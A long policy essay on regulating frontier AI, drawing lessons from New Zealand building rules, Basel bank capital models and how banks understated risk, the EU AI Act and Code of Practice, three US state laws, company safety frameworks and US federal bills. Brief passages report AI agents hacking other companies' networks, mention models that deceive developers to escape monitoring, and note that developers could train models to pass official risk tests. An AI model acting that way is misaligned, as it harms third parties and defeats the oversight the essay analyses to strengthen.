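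New Zealand tightened its rules mainly by adding prescriptions and assessing the councils that approve buildings. In 2003 a revised standard barred untreated timber from outside walls, according to slides published by the ICC, an American organisation that writes building codes. The Building Act of 2004 required each council to pass an outside assessment of its staff, resources and procedures, or hand the work to a council that had passed. The code still required the same outcome. Its ban on damaging leaks had been strict enough from the start, but was too vague to enforce before the damage appeared.

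### Giving the regulator something to challenge

A safety case for an AI model could fail as the appraisals of New Zealand's walls did. A developer might present a test of its misuse filter, another company's review of that test, and a statement that the model is safe if customers use it as instructed. A regulator without its own testers would have little basis for rejecting the case. The regulator therefore needs the right to run or commission tests on the whole product, including the tools and customer software connected to it, because safeguards that work separately may fail together.

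The analysis should also be able to change what the developer does. The regulator could require each safety case to list the safeguards the developer considered, the ones it added because of the analysis, and its reasons for rejecting the others. If three successive cases led to no changes, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the work had become a formality, although the model might also be very safe. The staff who operate the model should write the case, or at least be able to explain it without a consultant.

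If a second team given the same evidence produces a risk estimate ten times higher or lower than the developer's, the developer's estimate should not be used to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, though it may still help in choosing between two safeguards. The developer would need other grounds for leaving out a proven safeguard.

Accepting a safety case indefinitely would make little sense for a product that may change every few weeks. An AI approval could expire after a fixed period, even without a major update. Between reviews, the regulator could track near misses, such as attacks that got past one safeguard before another stopped them. Developers would have to report these events even when nobody was harmed, and no private settlement should keep them from the regulator.

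## Bank capital rules based on the banks' own risk models

Offshore operators could use their own calculations to argue about which safeguards the law required. Bank regulators gave firms' calculations more weight by putting banks' own risk estimates into the formula that sets their minimum capital. A bank that reports less risk can therefore hold less capital. AI developers would be in a similar position under any law that ties safeguards to estimated risk, because they hold most of the data and build many of the tests.

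Bank capital rules require banks to have a minimum amount of capital, the part of their funding that comes from shareholders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Shareholders often prefer to put in less because governments insure deposits and may rescue a large bank, leaving the public with part of the cost of a failure. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees minimum standards that each country must then write into its own rules.

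The Committee's first standard, in 1988, used fixed risk weights. A company loan generally had a weight of 100 percent, and banks needed capital worth 8 percent of their weighted assets. A €1 million loan to a company therefore required €80,000 of capital, whether the borrower was sound or nearly bankrupt. Since weaker companies would pay more interest, the rule gave banks a reason to lend to them.

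### Checking a model against daily losses

In 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models for market risk, the risk of losing money when the prices of shares, bonds or currencies move. The model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. The bank must hold capital of at least 3 times a ten-day version of this estimate.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains how supervisors check the model. Every quarter, the bank counts how many of the past year's roughly 250 trading days had a loss larger than the model's one-day estimate. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed the estimate on 1% of days, or 2.5 days a year on average. A count of five or more leads to a higher multiplier.

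| Days in 250 with a loss above the estimate | Capital multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses really exceed the estimate on 3 days in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | Below 0.1% | 22.1% |

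An accurate model therefore has a 10.8 percent chance of reaching the penalty range in any year, if each day's result is independent of the others. Over ten separate years, the chance of at least one such year is about two in three. If losses exceed a bad model's estimate on 2 days in 100, twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44 percent chance of having fewer than five such days in a year and avoiding the penalty range.

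The Committee concluded that no single cut-off could keep both errors rare, so it graded the response by the number of excesses. With five to nine, supervisors presume that the multiplier should rise unless the bank shows that its model is sound and that the excesses have another cause, such as a sudden rise in market volatility. With ten or more, the increase is almost automatic, and the bank must start improving the model immediately. Supervisors can also forbid a bank to use a seriously flawed model.

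The penalties remove most of the gain from understating risk. If daily results follow a bell curve and losses exceed a model's estimate on 3 days in 100, the estimate is about 19 percent too low. Without penalties, the bank would therefore hold 19 percent too little capital. With penalties, the average multiplier, weighted by the chances in the table, is about 3.63 for this model and 3.05 for an accurate one, which reduces the saving to about 4 percent. The saving could be larger in practice, because real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts and supervisors may accept a bank's excuses.

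Counting the days when losses exceed the model's estimate also leaves out the size of the excess. If the one-day estimate is €30 million, a loss of €31 million counts the same as a loss of €300 million, although the Basel Committee told supervisors to take the difference into account. The Committee has since replaced the 1996 framework, and its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* covers backtesting for individual trading desks, since one desk's gains can hide another desk's faulty model when results are combined.

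### From daily trades to yearly defaults

The second Basel standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, extended the use of banks' models to loans. A bank estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts this into a risk weight. The bank needs about €5.19 of capital for an unsecured €100 loan to a company with a 0.38 percent chance of default, compared with €8 under the fixed weights.

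Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital requirements. German banks had to show that they had already used the model internally for at least three years, and had to check it against actual defaults every year. But each borrower provides only one result a year. Suppose a bank has 100 loans and puts the chance of default at 0.06 percent when it is really 0.53 percent. The bank would have a 59 percent chance of seeing no defaults that year, so its supervisor would probably have no evidence that the estimate was about nine times too low.

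### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany introduced the new standard in stages, which let researchers compare loans under both sets of rules. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach. These banks moved whole groups of loans to it as supervisors approved each model, and meanwhile kept the rest under fixed weights. They reported estimated chances of default for both kinds of loan, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans already under the model-based approach.

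The table gives averages for these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Loans under the model-based approach | Loans still under fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

These averages could differ because the two groups contained different borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two banks in the same year, with one loan under each approach, and compared the two banks' estimates of the chance that the company would default. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

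The errors were also largest where they saved banks the most capital. Under the capital formula, cutting a very low estimate of default probability saves more capital than cutting a high one by the same amount. Among the quarter of model-based loans that the banks rated safest, the average estimated default probability was 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted. Banks with less spare capital also gave lower estimates than banks with more, even for the same company in the same year.

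Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. That figure partly reflects the recession. In 2008 the banks' estimates were 1.5 percentage points below actual default rates, but the gap had narrowed to 0.3 points by 2010. The comparison with loans under fixed weights is stronger evidence, because those loans went through the same recession and the banks' estimates for them were, on average, slightly too high.

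### Gaming without fraud

A bank could lower its risk estimates by using the judgement that the rules allowed, for example by giving little weight to a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write illegal software to cheat on emissions tests. They found no significant drop in the estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new approach. Supervisors could easily have noticed such a drop. The underestimation was worse for loans issued in the year after the reform than in the year before.

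Some of this understatement of risk may have been unintentional. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the business. The register then records the most optimistic estimate, even if every bank is honest. But the banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. This evidence covers only a small part of the sample, and the researchers had to work out the interest rates from other data.

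Supervisors would have struggled to spot the pattern because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rate on each loan. The researchers could pool the results of 45 banks over five years. An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by collecting all developers' risk estimates and test results in one format and looking for errors that consistently favour the developer.

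Having the regulator build the models might reduce the bias. Behn and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem, because banks would learn which borrowers' risk the official model underestimates and lend more to them. An AI developer could similarly train its model to do well on an official risk test without making the model safer.

The reform also favoured large banks, which could afford the modelling. Banks that adopted the approach increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that did not. The new rule was more exact than the fixed weights, but it required less capital for loans that were at least as risky. A later review (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) recommends simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of a bank's total assets without adjusting for risk.

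### A limit on what models can save

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors became stricter about approving models. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. The Basel Committee also set minimums for some of the estimates banks put into the formula, and finished a reform package that included an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula would give.

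If a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard formula and €50 billion under its own models, an 8 percent capital requirement would be €4 billion without the floor. The floor raises the asset figure to €72.5 billion and the requirement to €5.8 billion, which the bank could not reduce by lowering its own estimates further.

The floor doesn't make the estimates accurate. In the German study, the average risk weight under the banks' models was about 80 percent of the average under fixed weights. A bank with that ratio across all its assets would be above the floor, so it could keep the full reduction in required capital.

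The floor can also bring back the problem with the 1988 rules. Once the floor determines a bank's requirement, a safe loan and a risky one in the same standard category need the same extra capital. Regulators can reduce this by making the categories finer, but that requires someone other than the bank to measure risk better.

### Where adoption stands in 2026

The standards were due to take effect in January 2023, with up to five more years to phase in some parts. By September 30, 2026, the output floor was in force in about 85 percent of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions, but the new market-risk rules were in force in a little over 40 percent. Just under half had implemented the whole package.

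A floor can be in force but still below its final level. Investment Executive reported that in February 2025 Canada's regulator indefinitely postponed further increases, citing uncertainty about when other countries would act. It promised banks at least two years' notice before resuming them. International standards can therefore stall even after governments agree on them, because each regulator worries about putting its own banks at a disadvantage.

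The United States plans to rely less on banks' models. The largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirements in two ways, one of which uses their own models. In March 2026 regulators proposed a single set of standard methods that would end the model-based approach to credit risk (Orrick, 2026). For market risk, banks would use a more restrictive mix of models and standard methods (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026). An earlier proposal failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors. On December 1 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

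### Catastrophes leave almost nothing to count

Banks can check a trading model against actual profits and losses about 250 times a year, whereas an estimate of catastrophic AI risk gets almost no such checks. If the estimate were 1 in 10,000 a year, even ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help a regulator tell whether it was accurate or 100 times too low.

Backtesting could still work for results that arrive often. Before each independent test of a model or its safeguards, a developer could state an upper limit that it expects the result to exceed only 1 time in 20. Over 100 tests, an accurate developer's results would exceed its limits 5 times on average, with about a 3 percent chance of 10 or more. If the limits were so low that results exceeded them 15 percent of the time, the chance of 10 or more would be 94 percent. The regulator could require a developer that reached 10 to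 use a larger safety margin in its other estimates.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Even if they are, forecasting test results well does not show that a developer can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The German banks' errors were largest for the loans that defaulted least often, so a good record on frequent events is a weak reason to trust a firm's estimates of rare ones. For catastrophic harms, a law could require a standard set of safeguards and use a developer's own estimate only to add to them.

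## Frontier AI rules already adopted in the EU, three US states and company frameworks

Bank regulators wrote the capital formula and let banks supply some of the inputs, whereas the frontier AI rules adopted so far let developers set much of the standard themselves. Under the EU's code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois, developers are expected to write a safety framework and follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while more modest ones close to industry practice became law. The strictness of these rules therefore depends heavily on what companies put in their frameworks, and on whether anything can make them commit to more.

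### The EU's duties and who they cover

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not define an acceptable level of systemic risk.

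The effect of the computing threshold can change without an amendment, as the Delaney clause's did when laboratory instruments improved. As training runs grow, the same threshold covers more models. The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or add criteria based on capability. Otherwise the duties will spread to models well behind the frontier and take up the regulator's time, without becoming stricter for the leading developers.

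### Thresholds that the developer sets

The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and most of the relevant companies have signed it. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company must define risk tiers based on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, one tier might cover models that can exploit known software flaws, and a higher tier those that can break into a whole network unaided. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached, so that there is always a further threshold.

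For each tier, the framework describes the safeguards the company would need. It also includes forecasts of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. A regulator could compare these forecasts with what happens, as bank supervisors do with forecasts from trading models, although each forecast could be checked against only one outcome.

The company also decides what level of risk is acceptable. It must set that level in advance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It must also justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. The risk estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite decisions, and both might comply.

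The Code requires a safety margin but gives no figure. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that underestimated its abilities, and attackers who get around safeguards. Companies must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. For example, if a company's past tests found only half the success rate that outside experts later achieved, it could double its next result, treating a 20 percent success rate as 40 percent. A more accurate test would justify a smaller correction. The Code permits this kind of calculation but does not require it.

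### "State of the art" as a moving standard

Under the Code, a company's framework, model evaluations, risk models and risk estimates must all be at least "state of the art". A company may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. The duty can become stricter without any change to the text if someone develops a better test. By contrast, the EPA's floor for toxic air pollutants stays at the level the cleanest plants had reached when the agency set it.

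The Code also requires a company to reassess its framework every 12 months after a model's release, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework is inadequate. For its most capable models, the company must send the AI Office an updated report every six months. No update is required for a model that has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as no more dangerous than a model already judged safe.

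Better measurement can force an earlier update. The company must revise its report if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code gives a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example of such a reason. The Clean Air Act had no such trigger, so the EPA took years to revisit its limits on ethylene oxide. Under the Code, however, the company is the first to judge whether its case still holds, and it has little reason to look for tests that would undermine it.

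The phrase "state of the art" also needs someone to interpret it. The most advanced test for biological risk may still be poor, so a company could meet the standard without knowing much about the danger. A developer that publishes a better safeguard may raise the standard for itself as well as its rivals, which gives it a reason not to publish.

The Code's security duty can loosen automatically, because a company need not apply the security measures to a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. This is reasonable for a single company, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But a developer that openly releases a powerful model removes the security duty from every weaker closed model in the industry.

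The drafters wanted the Code itself updated regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Tests can become outdated well within two years, so keeping them current between updates depends largely on the "state of the art" wording.

The Act originally let the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) withdrew that power, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but those that have not signed one must show compliance in some other way.

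### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It can also punish a provider just for refusing a request for information. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", so it will usually try to negotiate before imposing penalties.

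The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the rules faced what Euronews called their first test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

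*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. The Act's reach matters because an agent can do damage during a developer's own tests, before anyone in the EU can buy the model. The Code covers risks during development, but it is voluntary.

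Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. They praised the existing staff but warned in 2025 that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow frontier developments. An office in that position would struggle to tell a company that its tests were no longer state of the art.

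### High-risk rules that were meant to wait for standards

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and for AI in products such as medical devices. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products a year later, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start dates depend on when the standards were ready.

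The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the proposal beside Parliament's changes. Under the proposal, once the Commission decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available, the rules would apply 6 months later for uses such as hiring and 12 months later for AI in products. Without that decision, they would apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products. A decision on February 1, 2027 would have started the hiring rules on August 1, four months before the final date.

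This was close to an obligation that begins when the means of checking compliance are ready. It also had a deadline, which Schuett and colleagues' plan for moving from principles to rules lacks. But "available" is a weak test, because a standard can exist even if independent assessors would get different results using it, and the Commission could have relied on its own guidelines instead.

Parliament replaced the condition with fixed dates, and the final law kept them. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, the latest dates the Commission had proposed, whether or not the standards are ready. The law directs the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the public can no longer benefit from an earlier start.

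The EU published the new law on July 24, 2026, nine days before the rules for uses such as hiring would have applied. Companies that had already paid to comply gained nothing over rivals that had waited. Judge Leventhal saw the same problem in relaxing car exhaust limits at the last moment.

The same law contains a limited anti-backsliding clause. The Commission may switch off some high-risk requirements where other EU product rules give equal or better protection, but only if this does not reduce the overall level of protection. The clause applies only to that power, so it did not prevent the delay.

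The EU was willing to ban an outcome directly where the harm is easy to recognise. The July law prohibits AI systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lack adequate safeguards. An inspector can test a system by trying to produce such an image, but could not check a similar ban on models that "contribute to a catastrophe" in that way.

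### Three state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because each applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use.

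| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework, reviewed yearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside assessment | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Same as California | Yearly independent audit |
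| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

The laws fix the subjects a framework must cover and leave the content to the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, lists ten subjects. They include how the developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could set very high thresholds and still cover every subject on the list.

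Illinois and California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes the developer's promises enforceable, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer writes that it will delay release if a model completes a test attack in more than 1 in 100 attempts, and another writes that it "may consider" a delay where appropriate. If a model succeeded in 2 out of 100 attempts, the first developer could be fined for releasing it, but the second could release it without violating its framework.

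The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, which is 200 times the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. But a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might drive away customers and cost the company more than the fine.

### Incident reports that may be rare

Illinois defines critical incidents so narrowly that its reports may provide little data for measuring risk. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone might not count as a critical incident.

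The EU's Code goes further, requiring companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights within 15. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A later report must include any related patterns the company has found, such as data on near misses. In Norway's offshore industry, near misses revealed a lack of progress that a count of fatal accidents would have hidden. American states that want similar evidence would need to collect reports of harmless failures too.

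### What could make the state laws stricter

Illinois and California require a developer to review its framework every year and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Neither state requires the new version to be at least as protective as the old one, so a developer could raise a threshold, explain that rivals had done so, and still comply.

From January 2029, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. California officials must consider every year whether the definitions of the models and companies covered need updating. In both states, only the legislature can change the statute. New York gave oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. This could allow quicker updates to the requirements, to the extent that the office can write binding rules on what frameworks contain.

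Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if the state agency has found that the federal incident reporting and audit requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. This prevents a company from choosing a weaker federal programme, although Congress could still override the state law.

Illinois requires developers to pay fees that cover the cost of running its law, so the agency does not have to rely on the state budget. Reliance on budget funding was one weakness that slowed the EPA's reviews of toxic pollutants. The Illinois agency will still have to find people who can evaluate a frontier model.

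### What the Illinois auditors will check

According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required outside checks, and California added a similar duty in July 2025, but both states removed the requirement before the final text. Of the three states, only Illinois kept one. Its law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can limit note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's framework rules, describes any important departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish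 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit therefore mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If a framework requires three tests before release, the auditor can confirm that staff ran them, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether three tests were enough or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As a result, a developer with a weak framework could still get excellent results in its audit every year.

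This is still more than the other two states require. An auditor who reads the unredacted results may notice that a company ignored a warning. Several years of reports in a common format would also show which promises companies tend to break. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so audits could become more demanding as the profession develops. Until then, auditors might rely on the developer's own account of its tests, as New Zealand's building appraisals relied on manufacturers' sales literature.

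### How much company frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion.

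| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

These figures help show which duties a law could tighten now. Companies could improve their governance the most by copying one another, which requires no new way to measure risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of risk analysis are still being developed. A legislature could require a senior risk officer and an internal audit now. The median score for having a dedicated risk officer was zero, and 7 of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

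Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also kept wide discretion over important decisions, including whether to pause development, and often left unclear who had the final say.

The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The criteria come from SaferAI, an organisation that wants AI companies to copy the risk management of older industries, and different weights would change the totals. The gap between typical and best practice is probably more reliable than any company's exact score, because it does not depend on an ideal that nobody has reached.

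### Learning or backsliding

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clearly justifying the change. If a company does not explain its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the EU Code with several frameworks that companies revised in 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The revisions went in different directions.

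In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a main tracked risk and left it to other company policies. It reserved its strictest process for risks that met several conditions, including that the company could measure them. This helps a company concentrate on thresholds it can apply, but a serious danger may get less attention because nobody has found a good way to test for it. Five months later, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

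In its revision, OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These are real limits, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. If several companies adopt such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

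In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model under its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. It replaced the promise with public safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should adopt. The company argued that capability tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that a pause by one careful developer might leave less careful ones to determine how fast the technology advances.

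One reason to see these changes as learning is that the companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had tried to apply them. A modest promise that a company keeps may do more good than one that proves impossible to keep or depends on a test nobody can interpret. The public may also learn more from regular risk reports than from a threshold that the company says it has not reached.

Someone who sees backsliding can point out that Anthropic relaxed its security standard just before having to meet it, and dropped its promise to pause as its models became more capable. The tests are indeed ambiguous, as the small trials of biological uplift show, but that supports a larger safety margin at least as well as it supports a weaker promise. The argument about rivals is a reason for governments to bind all developers, but it doesn't show whether the original safeguards were excessive.

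The evidence fits both readings, because a company can learn that a commitment is badly designed and also benefit from dropping it. A law could make the effect of a revision easier to see by requiring the developer to apply both the old and new frameworks to its next model. If only the old framework would have delayed the release, the developer would have to publish that difference and explain what it had learned about the risk that justified the revision.

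## United States federal testing and the bills that would set binding standards

The state laws let developers write most of their own standard. The federal government has set one standard, for AI models' hacking ability, but it is classified and the testing programme is voluntary. Several bills and blueprints from 2026 would introduce public, binding rules. They differ on who should judge whether a model is safe enough, whether a company may release it while the answer is uncertain, and who can tighten the requirements later.

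### A secret benchmark and a voluntary accord

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking ability in April 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking. A model that exceeds the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

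Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or knowing whether the threshold has been tightened or loosened. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this leaves no outsider to catch errors, and recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money. Two such teams could run the same classified test separately and compare results.

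The government soon went beyond voluntary testing. On June 12 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that this effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", improvised from powers not designed for AI, that gave the company no due process.

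In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments without deadlines. The White House published deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

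Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor might also start work a month before the company has any minimum standards for its controls.

### Are officials holding back releases on unspecified criteria?

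*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

The evidence supports the part of the claim about criteria. The executive order does not publicly define a covered frontier model or give criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order does call for a threshold for hacking, so that benchmark is more accurately called "unpublished" than "unspecified", but the public cannot check it in either case.

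The word "regularly" is harder to confirm. The Fable 5 order is a clear case, but it removed a model that was already public. The executive order sets up voluntary access and does not require approval. Still, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That suggests officials were already using an informal veto. If companies delay models because officials ask them to, there may be no formal orders to count.

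### The FRONTIER Act and the test of benefits against risks

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its heaviest duties depend on a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the government. Unlike the Illinois auditors, this assessor must judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

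The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If an assessor compares expected benefits with expected losses, the model passes as long as the annual chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 20. If the benefits double, the permitted chance doubles to 1 in 10. The duty could therefore loosen as models become more useful, without any amendment to the bill.

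The test also requires no further effort once a model passes. If a passing model's expected loss were $1 billion a year, a $10 million safeguard that halved it would clearly be worth buying. British offshore law would require it, but the July definition would not, because the model's benefits already exceed its risk. The test does avoid the Delaney clause's problem of banning something useful over a trivial risk.

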